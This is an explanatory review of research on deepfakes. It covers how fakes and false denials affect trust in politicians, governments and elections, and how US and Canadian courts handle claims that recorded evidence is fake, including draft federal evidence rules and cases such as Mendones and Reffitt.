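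Outlets can also risk their own reputation by using synthetic images. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI-generated picture, with or without a credit or label. On average, the type of picture made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. Most readers could not reliably remember where the image had come from. Fewer of those who recognised the AI picture wanted the newsletter, though people who notice AI pictures may already be more demanding readers.

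## Trust in politicians, government and elections

A fabricated video of a politician taking a bribe could lower viewers' trust in that politician. Viewers may also start to doubt genuine recordings of other politicians doing wrong, or lose confidence in the government or in elections. Any of these losses can occur without the others. For example, a viewer who turns against the politician because of the video does so because she still trusts video.

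### What a fake does to the politician it shows

In autumn 2020, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether deepfake videos are unusually good at spreading a false scandal. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes their two experiments on a representative sample of 5,724 Americans. In one, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a sketch with an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack advertisement or no addition.

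The video convinced 42% of people that the scandal had happened, the audio clip 44% and the written story 42%. People who saw the video thought worse of Warren, but not significantly worse than people who heard or read the same story, or who saw the attack advertisement. The accusation seems to have hurt opinions of her regardless of format. But the deepfakes date from 2020, so the result is a poor guide to what current generators can do.

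Newer experiments have produced conflicting results on whether video makes a false scandal more harmful. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fakes about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. The fake videos substantially harmed reputations, but the text-only versions did not. In an Irish experiment, researchers invented plausible but damaging stories about Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, and presented them as audio, video or text. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that the deepfakes could fool voters but may not have done better than plain text. The experiments used different politicians and scandals, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

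People can also think worse of a politician after watching a video they don't believe. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that Michael Hameleers and colleagues found this among more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Their paper, *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, appeared in March 2026, but they ran the experiment in 2021.

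Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, apparently sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an extreme speech against immigrants. Some people read media literacy tips beforehand, and others read a fact-check afterwards. Everyone answered questions on the first day and again two and five days later.

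Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, yet their opinions of Pelosi and Buma fell. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, partly because people who already disliked them had low opinions to begin with. Among the Americans, a second viewing lowered opinions of Pelosi further without making the words attributed to her any more believable. The deepfakes did not change participants' political views, and Americans who watched the Pelosi deepfake were no more sympathetic to the riot.

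It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from people who disbelieved the video. A low average believability rating can include a minority who believed it, and their opinions may have fallen furthest. A genuine speech may also improve opinions of the speaker, so comparing the deepfake with one could overstate its harm. A third group that read the same extreme words, labelled as invented, would have helped to separate these possibilities.

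Fact-checks made participants even less likely to believe the deepfakes but did not restore the politicians' reputations, and the literacy tips had almost no effect. Dan, by contrast, found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Perhaps there was little false belief to correct because the deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma contradicted what people knew about them. A false corruption story is easier to believe, so a correction can help more.

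By the end of the week, the damage to both politicians had mostly faded, even without a successful correction. This is reassuring about a single clip that appears mid-campaign, but less so about one that appears the night before a vote or that opponents keep repeating.

The Pelosi and Buma deepfakes had small visual glitches and used actors' voices. Students at Utah Valley University made more convincing fakes with publicly available tools for a study published in June 2026. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues) asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented federal housing proposal, showed each a video for or against it, then asked again. Some videos showed a real speaker and others a synthetic version. Participants learned only afterwards that their video might have been a deepfake. Of those who had watched a synthetic speaker, 58.7%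 thought the video was real and 16.4% identified it as a deepfake.

Across both kinds of video, 56.5% of participants answered "real", 19.3% answered "deepfake", and the rest were unsure. If equal numbers watched each kind, about 54% of those who saw a genuine video called it real and 22% called it a deepfake. Participants therefore suspected the real speakers slightly more often than the synthetic ones, but the difference could be due to chance, and they could not tell the two apart. Familiarity with deepfakes did not help either. People who were "extremely familiar" with them answered correctly 40.5% of the time, and people who were "not at all familiar" did so 41.9% of the time.

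Amacher and colleagues conclude that the deepfakes changed voters' opinions as effectively as real videos. Opinions changed by similar amounts after both kinds of video, but that doesn't show that either kind persuaded anyone. Every participant watched a video, so nobody knows how much their answers would have changed without one, and some people answer differently when asked the same question twice. The researchers also measured the size of each change but ignored its direction, so a voter who turned against the proposal after watching an advertisement for it would count as influenced, just like one who turned in favor of it.

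In the study, participants rated the synthetic speakers about as trustworthy as the real ones, as truth-default theory predicts when nobody notices a fake. Despite its title, the study did not measure trust in politicians or elections.

### When a politician calls a genuine recording fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran the largest tests of the liar's dividend, five American experiments that covered written reports as well as video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel re-examined the question for video alone in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* and reached a different answer.

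The American participants read or watched a real story about embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two from each party. The politician then either made no response or claimed that the story was fake. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed political opponents for spreading lies. Syria's president Bashar al-Assad took the first approach when he dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying that people can forge anything these days.

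Both versions of the false denial worked against written stories, raising support for the politician by roughly 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became a little more favourable. The denials failed against video in three of four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, the version that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

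The German experiment used genuine videos of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas and Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words during speeches. Participants imagined finding the video on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On average, participants rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology.

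| | American experiments | German experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | February 2021 to November 2022 | Early 2024 |
| Participants | 15,287 adults, similar to the population in age, sex and race | 182 people, 63% of them students |
| Scandal | Insensitive or embarrassing remarks | Apparent drunkenness during a speech |
| False claim about a video compared with | Silence | An apology |
| Outcome | Willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician | Perceived leadership ability |
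| Effect with video | None in three tests, 0.14 standard deviations in the fourth | About one standard deviation |

The most important difference is that the German study compared the lie with an apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms that he was, and people will naturally think him a worse leader. The German result may therefore reflect the harm the apology did more than the benefit of the lie. Grohmann and colleagues suggest adding a group that hears no response, which would separate the two effects.

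Their own figures support this reading. The deepfake claim made participants more suspicious of the video. Their average rating was 3.7 after the apology and 4.7 after the claim, on a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") through 4 ("undecided") to 7 ("technically manipulated"). But this extra suspicion accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22 points by which the liars outscored the apologisers. Even that split is uncertain, because people who thought well of the politician for other reasons may have been readier to accept the denial.

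One of the American experiments also compared a false claim with an apology, but only for written stories. The claim helped the politician more than the apology did, by 0.10 standard deviations, about a tenth of the German effect. The type of scandal and the question asked matter a lot. Being drunk bears directly on someone's ability to lead, and the German participants knew nothing else about either politician.

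The two teams tested different people in different countries, with different scandals, so their results don't show that people became readier to accept false denials between 2022 and 2024. The American research allows a fairer comparison over time, since its November 2022 experiment repeated the one from February 2021. The claim blaming opponents did not significantly affect support for politicians caught on video in the first experiment, but had a modest effect in the second. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had dropped from 22% to 8%. Growing awareness of deepfakes could explain the change, but so could the second experiment's timing, just after an election, when party feeling runs high, or its use of a different company to recruit participants.

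Voters can support a politician without believing his denial. In most of the American experiments, researchers measured belief by asking people whether they believed "the story", which could have meant the scandal or the denial. The question in the last experiment was whether the politician had really made the remark. Among people who read a written story with no denial, 44% believed that he had, compared with about 36% of those who also read a denial calling the story fake.

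In an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart, falsely calling an authentic political video misinformation or disinformation lowered its credibility, even when the accusation came some time after the video. The effect was still there three days later among the 788 participants who returned. People found the harsher charge of disinformation less believable than the charge of misinformation. Neither charge changed their views on the policy discussed in the video.

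These results leave little doubt that a false denial can make some people question a genuine video. It is less certain that the denial also helps the politician. A correction may remove the benefit, since in one of the American experiments a fact-check that rejected the denial eliminated the gain in support. But that experiment used written stories and showed participants the fact-check immediately, whereas a real politician may benefit from days of doubt before anyone publishes one.

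Neither the American nor the German research found that a false denial reduces general trust in the media. The American research compared denial with silence, and the German research compared it with an apology. The German sample was small. Average trust was about 0.1 points lower on a five-point scale after the deepfake claim, with a rough margin of error of 0.28 points, so a fall of almost 0.4 points is still possible. The American samples were much larger and provide stronger evidence that one false denial does not make people distrust the press.

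In the American comparison, the denials probably left trust in the media unchanged while the apology raised it, because an apology confirms that the journalists got the story right. People who read the false claim trusted the media 0.12 standard deviations less than people who read the apology. The gap was nearly as large (0.09) for people who read a plain denial that never mentioned fake news.

### Political allegiance and belief in genuine recordings

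People can reject a genuine recording even when the politician hasn't denied it. In the other 2020 experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger, participants watched eight news clips and tried to pick out the deepfakes. One authentic clip showed Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. Half of the Republicans believed it was real, compared with 20% of the Democrats. Another authentic clip showed Donald Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, and 81% of Republicans but only 58% of Democrats believed it was real. Washington University in St. Louis reports that partisans differed more over authentic clips than over deepfakes.

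Allegiance is the obvious explanation, but familiarity may have contributed, since Republicans were perhaps more likely to have already seen the Obama clip in outlets that criticised him. The experiment shows that "deepfake" is a convenient reason for rejecting an unwelcome clip. But people dismissed bad news about their own side long before deepfakes existed, and the experiment can't show how many would have rejected the clip anyway, for instance by saying it was taken out of context.

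A clip's content also mattered more than its appearance. Only 21% of participants spotted a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which Trump announced his resignation. Lucas argues that this limits a deepfake's power to cause a scandal, because the more outrageous the event, the fewer people believe it. The damage to Pelosi and Buma suggests that this limit is weak.

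Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Sudan's civil war. The army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by a general known as Hemedti, since April 2023. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) analysed the most-liked replies to X posts about two disputed recordings, one fake and one genuine.

In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter, Jonny Gould, posted the fake, an AI-generated recording of a conversation in which al-Burhan seemed to order an attack on civilians. Of 106 replies, 82% expressed distrust and 9% trust. But only about a tenth of the reasons people gave for their distrust concerned AI. More often they attacked Gould (37%), disputed his facts (19%) or declared their support for the army (15%). Another 16% of the reasons came from people who accepted the recording as real but objected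 to what Gould said about it, for example by arguing that the army was right to occupy the buildings.

The 82% therefore greatly overstates how many people recognised the fake. They reached the right conclusion, but for reasons that would have applied equally to a genuine recording. Mohamed warns that a better-judged fake, posted by someone the audience likes, might meet much less resistance.

The genuine recording caught the politician Mubarak Ardol and others discussing the 2018 revolution in terms that embarrassed them. In July 2023 Ardol claimed it was AI-generated. Only two of 105 replies accepted this, and 91% expressed distrust. Many people pointed out that the speakers talked over each other and used private jokes and local slang, which they thought AI could not yet imitate. Others said they had long known what kind of man he was. This clear attempt to benefit from the liar's dividend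 failed, at least among the people who replied.

Ardol's audience knew him, whereas the German students judged two strangers from Texas and Connecticut. His poor reputation probably hurt him more than anything on the recording. Current generators produce dialogue along with background sound, so the argument about what AI could not do is weaker now, and more people might believe the same excuse.

A rumour about Hemedti had more success. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that he was dead and that every new video of him was AI-generated or showed a double. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Among 378 who had seen a video of Hemedti after the reports of his death, 53% believed it was real and 47% rejected it or were unsure. A third of the 557 respondents said they had been happy to hear that he was dead.

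Mohamed treats all this as motivated reasoning, with people accepting whatever suits their side. The pattern fits, but Mohamed inferred people's allegiances from their comments rather than asking about them. The most-liked replies also please a particular crowd and may not resemble what ordinary readers thought. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, an earlier analysis of tweets about the Russian invasion of Ukraine, found similar behaviour. Some users called real footage fake, and some used "deepfake" as a general insult for information they disliked.

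The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had the same trouble as Hemedti. In March 2026, during the second week of the war with Iran, rumours spread that he had died. He gave a press briefing on video on March 12, and people circulated a blurred frame in which the edge of his palm looked like a sixth finger. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the footage was AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence.

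Netanyahu answered the rumours on March 15 with a video from a café near Jerusalem, in which he joked about them and held up both hands. Sceptics said his coffee should have spilled. The next day he posted a video of himself talking to people outdoors, and sceptics said his ring vanished for a moment. On March 17 he appeared with the American ambassador and counted his fingers again.

There were good reasons to believe the café video was real. Tuquero (2026) notes in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* that the café published its own pictures of the visit and that the beams and shelves matched earlier footage of the room. Chowdhury's outlet, BOOM, sent the video to a network of specialists, and three independent teams found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some detection tools flagged odd pixels around the cup, which the specialists attributed to the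 contrast with Netanyahu's dark jacket.

Fakes were also circulating, including an AI-generated video of a man resembling Netanyahu lying on rubble. But much of the doubt arose from genuine footage, which amateurs examined for faults they had learned to associate with AI, though compression and poor lighting can produce the same faults. Teaching people to look for extra fingers may help them reject crude fakes, as it did in the American training experiment, but it may also mislead them when they are looking at one blurry frame and want a particular answer.

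Tal Hagin, an analyst of information warfare, told Chowdhury that people were starting from a conclusion and looking for evidence to fit it. When someone showed them that Netanyahu had five fingers, they pointed to the coffee instead. It is less clear who these people were, and nobody seems to have asked about their politics. *Netanyahu Takes a Coffee Break to Swipe at Online Death Claims* (Benson, 2026) attributes the rumours to pro-Iran accounts, and an Iranian news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards had helped start an earlier one about Netanyahu's brother. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms in nine days, but that figure would include posts that mocked or denied the rumour, so it doesn't measure how many people believed it.

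A known institution can vouch for a recording effectively only to people who don't already regard it as a party to the dispute. The prime minister's account published these videos, and the sceptics suspected that account of lying. The café's pictures were better evidence than the official video because they came from someone else. The sceptics had some grounds for caution. Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance and propaganda, had recently found an Israeli-backed campaign using AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Alberto Fittarelli, on how exhausting it is to verify everything.

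### Campaign advertising made with AI

Four months later, in July 2026, Netanyahu himself posted an AI-generated video attacking Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief and his rival in the Israeli election campaign. In the video, Eisenkot runs towards a young man, then veers away to embrace Mansour Abbas, an Arab Israeli politician (Fox, 2026, *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot’s fallen son*). Many viewers thought the young man looked like Eisenkot's son Gal, who died in the fighting in Gaza. After the backlash, Netanyahu's party, Likud, issued a new version that replaced the young man with a woman (i24NEWS, 2026, *Netanyahu accused of mocking Eisenkot's slain son in AI-generated campaign ad*).

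The video angered viewers because they thought it was cruel. They accused Netanyahu of mocking a bereaved father, a complaint they could equally have made about a cartoon. If a video like this reduces trust in anyone, it is probably the politician who posted it.

Much political use of AI is open in this way. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* analyzes a database at Purdue University, focusing particularly on the 2024 American presidential election. Most of the political deepfakes in the database were not meant to mislead. Some were absurd jokes, some promoted a cause or taught people about deepfakes, and many flattered a candidate. The number of political deepfakes is therefore a poor measure of attempted deception, and an even worse measure of how often voters learn that a video has deceived them.

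However, people sometimes share synthetic media in ways its creator didn't intend. Mohamed describes a recording from March 2024 in which Hemedti seemed to plot with civilian politicians. A member of the public had made it with AI, and people knew at first that it was artificial. Others later shared it as authentic, and Sudan's national television broadcast it.

Politicians who openly use synthetic media might also make their own genuine videos easier to doubt. Someone who has seen Netanyahu's party invent a scene with Eisenkot has one more reason to question the next clip from the same account. An experiment could test this by showing people either a candidate's AI-made advertisement or a conventional one with the same message, and then a genuine video of that candidate.

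### Government and elections

Losing faith in one politician is different from losing faith in government. Ahmed and colleagues ran one of the few experiments to measure the latter, in which they showed Americans and Singaporeans a fake bridge collapse. They reasoned that people expect the government to keep bridges safe and hold it responsible when one falls, even if a private company built it. A picture of a collapse can therefore make people doubt the government's competence even when no politician appears in it.

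The picture raised distrust among the Americans but not significantly among the Singaporeans, who were less distrustful to begin with (2.51 out of 5 without the picture, compared with 3.19 for the Americans). The experiment could not establish that the two countries differ. If they do, Ahmed and colleagues suggest that America's polarised politics and Singapore's centralised media and high trust in institutions may explain why. A simpler possible explanation is Singapore's size. Someone in Arizona wouldn't expect to hear about a collapsed bridge in Detroit from people around them, but a collapse "in the west" of Singapore would be common knowledge within minutes, so the Singaporean participants may have doubted a disaster that nobody had mentioned to them.

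Among the Americans, the effect depended on education. In the researchers' statistical model, the picture raised distrust by:

1.208 − 0.181 × education

In the American sample, the picture added less distrust as education scores rose. It added almost 0.7 points at a score of 3, about 0.3 at the average score of 5.0, and nothing at about 6.7. This result is tentative. The researchers had left open whether reasoning ability would protect people, found no significant sign that it did, and then tried education as a substitute. The interaction between education and the picture only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and a pattern found after several attempts is more likely to be a fluke.

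People who blame a government for a bridge collapse that never happened are reacting reasonably to a false belief about one event. Learning that the bridge is still standing should, in principle, restore their trust. This needs testing, though, because the reputations of Pelosi and Buma did not recover after a fact-check.

Other evidence suggests that trust in institutions is fairly resistant. Hoes and colleagues tested misinformation warnings in three places and found that they mostly left this trust unchanged. Moderate and conservative Americans who visited fake news sites later had more confidence in political institutions. People may respond to false stories about a government according to whether they support it. If so, a fake could raise trust among some voters and lower it among others, with little change in the average.

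Confidence in elections is a separate kind of trust, the belief that officials let eligible people vote and count the votes correctly. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* notes that much of the popular understanding of the danger to elections is based on speculation, although experiments have become more common. The experiments on Warren, Pelosi, Buma and the housing proposal asked people about candidates, policies and clips, and a voter could give any answer to those questions and still expect an honest count.

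Fakes can also damage an election without damaging confidence in it. In January 2024, about 20,000 New Hampshire residents received an automated call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them to skip the state's primary. The deception depended on people trusting the voice. Anyone who followed the instruction lost their chance to vote in the primary and might never have learned that the call was fake.

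Even a clear fall in confidence would be hard to trace to synthetic media, because elections change confidence without it. Voters tend to think the count was fair if their side won and to doubt it if their side lost. Suppose two parties have the same number of supporters, and 70% of each group expect an honest count. If 85% of the winners and 50% of the losers later believe they got one, average confidence has fallen by only 2.5 points, but confidence among the losers has fallen by 20, without any fakes. Politicians can also widen this gap without synthetic media. Trump's false claims of widespread fraud after the 2016 and 2020 elections convinced many Americans before realistic video generators were available.

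The same problem applies to the American midterm elections of November 2026. A national poll taken after the vote would combine the effects of winning or losing, politicians' accusations and any fakes that people saw. But the midterms consist of hundreds of separate contests, so researchers could survey voters before and after the vote and compare supporters of a party's losing candidates in districts where many fakes circulated with those in districts where few did. They would need to allow for how close and bitter each contest was, since campaigners have most reason to make fakes where the result is in doubt. They would also have to ask about both the local and national counts, because a voter may trust the officials in her own county and suspect those everywhere else.

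## Trust in recorded evidence in court

Trust in recordings should hold in court if it holds anywhere, because the other side has a motive to expose a fake and the right to question whoever produced it. Courts also provide good evidence of behavioural trust, as distinct from the views on deepfakes that people report in surveys, because a judge who admits a video lets it affect someone's money or liberty.

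### How a recording reaches a jury

In an American federal court, the party offering a recording must authenticate it, or show that it is what they say it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is genuine. A recording can meet this standard even if the judge doubts it, as long as a reasonable jury could find it genuine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules, describes the threshold as low. A man who filmed a fight outside a bar can usually meet it by testifying that he filmed the fight and that the video shows what he saw. Rule 902 requires no such evidence for some items, including newspapers and sealed public records.

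After a judge admits a video, the jurors still decide whether it is real and how much it proves. Before they do, the opponent can cross-examine the person who filmed it, call an expert or play footage from another angle. The judge can also exclude an authenticated recording under Rule 403 if the risk of confusing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

A judge can throw out the lawsuit of someone who offers false evidence, and prosecutors can charge that person with perjury or obstruction of justice. Lawyers may not offer evidence they know is false. They also need some basis for accusing the other side of faking evidence, as Mitchell points out in an article for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*.

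Canadian law has a similar starting rule. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a person offering an electronic document must produce evidence "capable of supporting a finding" that it is what it purports to be. Courts also consider the computer system that recorded or stored the file, and they presume it was reliable if, for example, there is evidence that it was working properly. That helps show that nobody corrupted the file in storage, but a phone that is working properly will store a deepfake as accurately as a genuine video. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the Council issued updated guidance in October 2026 to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes.

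### How often judges hear that a recording is fake

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, asked federal trial judges whether anyone in their cases had challenged a video, photograph or sound recording as a deepfake. Of the 931 judges who replied, 15 said yes, 914 said no, and two did not answer the question. The Center's researchers reported these results in March, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026) includes them.

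Ten of the 15 had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Most of the district and magistrate judges among them had seen such challenges only in civil cases.

The survey is good evidence that lawyers do not habitually call genuine recordings fake, even though many defendants would benefit if a jury stopped believing a video and their lawyers have heard of deepfakes. The response rate was only 45%, but judges who had met a deepfake challenge probably had more reason to answer, so the true share of judges who have met one may be even lower than 1.6%. The survey is much weaker evidence about the number of fakes, because the Center asked about challenges, which would not include fakes that nobody noticed.

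Few of these disputes seem to end in a ruling. The researchers could trace only four cases from the judges' answers, and none contains a reasoned decision on whether AI had made a recording:

- In a New York civil case, the expert report supporting the challenge arrived too late, so the order gives little guidance on how a court would have decided the question.
- An Illinois dispute was about whether a party could show a zoomed-in clip of a video that the court had already admitted.
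- In Texas, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, and an innocent person was indicted as a result.
- The docket of the remaining case mentions no dispute at all.

The Texas case is the most troubling. Prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charges against the innocent person without explaining why in the record, and that first case contains no decision about fake evidence. The details came out only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant in open court for obstruction of justice.

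Judges disagree about what a party should have to show before they look into a claim that evidence is a deepfake. Among judges who had never faced such a claim, 82% said they would require the party to show something first. But only eight of the 17 judges who described what they had done in practice (including the two who skipped the opening question) had required anything. Even with so few judges, the difference is unlikely to be chance. Judges may find it easier to insist on a threshold in a questionnaire than when facing a worried litigant.

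Most judges who would set a threshold would not set it very high. In 42% of the 679 descriptions they wrote, judges would accept some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and in 35% they would accept an argument that went beyond speculation. They would insist on an expert in only 3%. Some judges named facts they would look for, such as a visible flaw in the video or proof that the person had never been to the place it shows.

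Starling Lab (2026), a research centre at Stanford, correctly reports that only five of the 15 judges with experience of a challenge favoured changing the rules, but it leaves out that 55% of the other judges did too. Overall, about 54% were in favour. Fifteen judges are too few to show that experience makes judges less keen on a new rule.

### Who would have to prove what under draft Rule 901(c)

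In 2025 the committee chose not to publish its draft rule on deepfake evidence for comment, but kept it on the agenda so that it could act quickly if problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*.

Suppose a tenant suing her landlord offers a phone recording in which he threatens her. Under the existing rule, her testimony that she made the recording and recognises his voice is enough for the jury to hear it.

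Under draft Rule 901(c), the landlord could not change this merely by calling the recording a deepfake. He would have to produce evidence from which a reasonable person could find that someone had used generative AI to fabricate all or part of the recording. He might show that he was on a plane at the time of the supposed conversation. He would normally have to give notice of this evidence before the trial, so that the tenant had time to answer it.

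If he succeeded, the tenant would then have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic. Her own testimony would usually no longer be enough. The committee explains that a witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is genuine, so honest recognition of a face or voice is weaker evidence than it used to be. She might instead produce the original file and the phone, or call a neighbour who heard the argument.

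The draft would change the outcome in fewer cases than a reader might expect from its length. The table applies to cases where the party offering the recording has a witness like the tenant.

| What the judge concludes | Under Rule 901(a) today | Under draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger has only asserted that the recording is fake | The jury gets it | The jury gets it |
| The challenger has real evidence, but the recording is probably genuine | The jury gets it | The jury gets it after an inquiry |
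| The recording is probably fake, but a reasonable jury could find it genuine | The jury gets it | The jury does not get it |
| No reasonable jury could find the recording genuine | The jury does not get it | The jury does not get it |

Only the third row differs. Today, a judge who puts the chance that a recording is genuine at 40% should normally let the jury decide, but the draft would require her to exclude it. That would keep out many fakes but also some genuine recordings, since four in ten of the recordings that a well-calibrated judge places at 40% are real.

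The law professor Rebecca Delfino wanted to go further and have judges rather than juries decide authenticity, because studies were beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes. According to Delfino in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, the committee dismissed the idea "out of hand". Moving the decision would help only if judges were better at it than jurors. Judges have no special ability to spot synthetic video, but they can order the parties to produce files and phones, and they give reasons that a higher court can review.

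The draft deals with particular recordings and does not directly address the possibility that jurors will hear so much about deepfakes that they stop believing any video. The committee thinks existing rules can handle lawyers who encourage such disbelief. In *United States v. Peterson*, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a judge overturned a judgment for the defendant after the defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

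These protections work only when judges use them. Mitchell describes a trial in which the defence asked an agent whether AI might have manipulated a video. The prosecution objected, and the defence lawyer could offer no support for the theory, but the court allowed the questions.

### Evidence that openly comes from AI

The committee also proposed Rule 707 for AI output that nobody disguises, such as a facial recognition match or a program's comparison of two works of art. This differs from Draft Rule 901(c), which covers a recording that somebody presents as real and somebody else suspects is synthetic.

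A software match can be authentic and still be wrong. A police technician can truthfully testify that the printout came from the department's software without knowing how often the software identifies the wrong person. If a human expert made the comparison, the court would examine the expert's methods under Rule 702. Rule 707 would apply the same tests to software output offered without an expert, so that a party could not avoid scrutiny by not calling one.

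The existing Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process produces an accurate result. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) called for a note explaining how this rule relates to Rule 707, and the revised draft includes one. Reliability is harder to prove than authenticity, so output that satisfies Rule 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but output that satisfies Rule 901(b)(9) may not satisfy Rule 707.

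The committee published Rule 707 in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Some thought it was too early for a rule. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many objected that "machine-generated" covered far too much. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead, requires notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system works. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

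### Why the committee decided to wait

On May 7, 2026, the committee advanced neither proposal. It decided that deepfakes did not justify amending Rule 901 for now, because courts had faced few examples despite years of commentary and only 15 judges in the survey had dealt with the issue. It also held back the revised Rule 707, which would need a second round of public comment. Members first wanted to hear from technologists and specialist lawyers about both drafts, including whether the courts need them.

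The committee scheduled a symposium on those questions for October 2026, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdening litigators and difficulty even defining AI.

Waiting could cause problems if fakes suddenly become common, since federal rules take years to change. Delfino warned in 2024 that judges would not get new tools for at least three to five years. The committee tried to reduce this delay by finishing the wording in advance, but the draft would still need public comment and several levels of approval. In the meantime, judges can use their existing powers, and many already require a challenger to offer some initial support for the challenge. But under Rule 901(a),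 they can't easily exclude a recording that they think is probably fake if a jury could accept it as real.

### The fake witness in Alameda County

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a landlord-tenant dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs offered fake evidence as genuine. The opposite problem arose at the trial of Guy Reffitt in Washington, where the defence suggested that genuine evidence might be fake.

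Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who represented themselves, asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to decide the case in their favour without a trial. Their exhibits included videos that supposedly showed a woman named Geri Haas testifying. Kolakowski became suspicious when she reviewed them. In her order, which EDRM quotes, she wrote that one exhibit appeared to show a real interaction with Haas, but that in two others Haas's face lacked expression and the video looped. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the speaker also seemed "generally robotic", chose odd words and did not pause where a person would. Her mouth did not match what she was saying.

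Kolakowski considered more than the exhibits' appearance. An order in July 2025 required the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits and submit sworn statements (eDiscovery Today, *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions*, 2025). They contested the judge's tentative ruling but did not appear at the hearing on September 9. Kolakowski dismissed the case that day with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again (Practice Source, *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*). She upheld the sanction in November (Mealey's, *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence*, 2025).

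The court handled this well, but the fake was poor. Almost everything that first raised suspicion was a flaw in the performance, and current generators produce natural speech with matching lips. A better fake of the same woman might have raised no suspicion. The defendants would then have had to notice that Haas had never said those words, perhaps by asking her. The right to question a witness protects a court better than a judge's ability to spot a fake by watching it, because questioning does not depend on the quality of the video.

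### The genuine video of Guy Reffitt

Reffitt was the first person to stand trial for the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. At the trial in March 2022, Reffitt's lawyer questioned an FBI agent about deepfakes and argued that prosecutors could not prove that an image of Reffitt at the Capitol, apparently wearing a holster, was unaltered (Gizmodo's *January 6 Rioter Tried to Use Deepfake Argument To Toss Aside Evidence*). In closing, the defence again told jurors they could not trust the video (BuzzFeed News' *The Defense In The First Jan. 6 Trial's Closing Argument*). The jury convicted Reffitt on all five counts.

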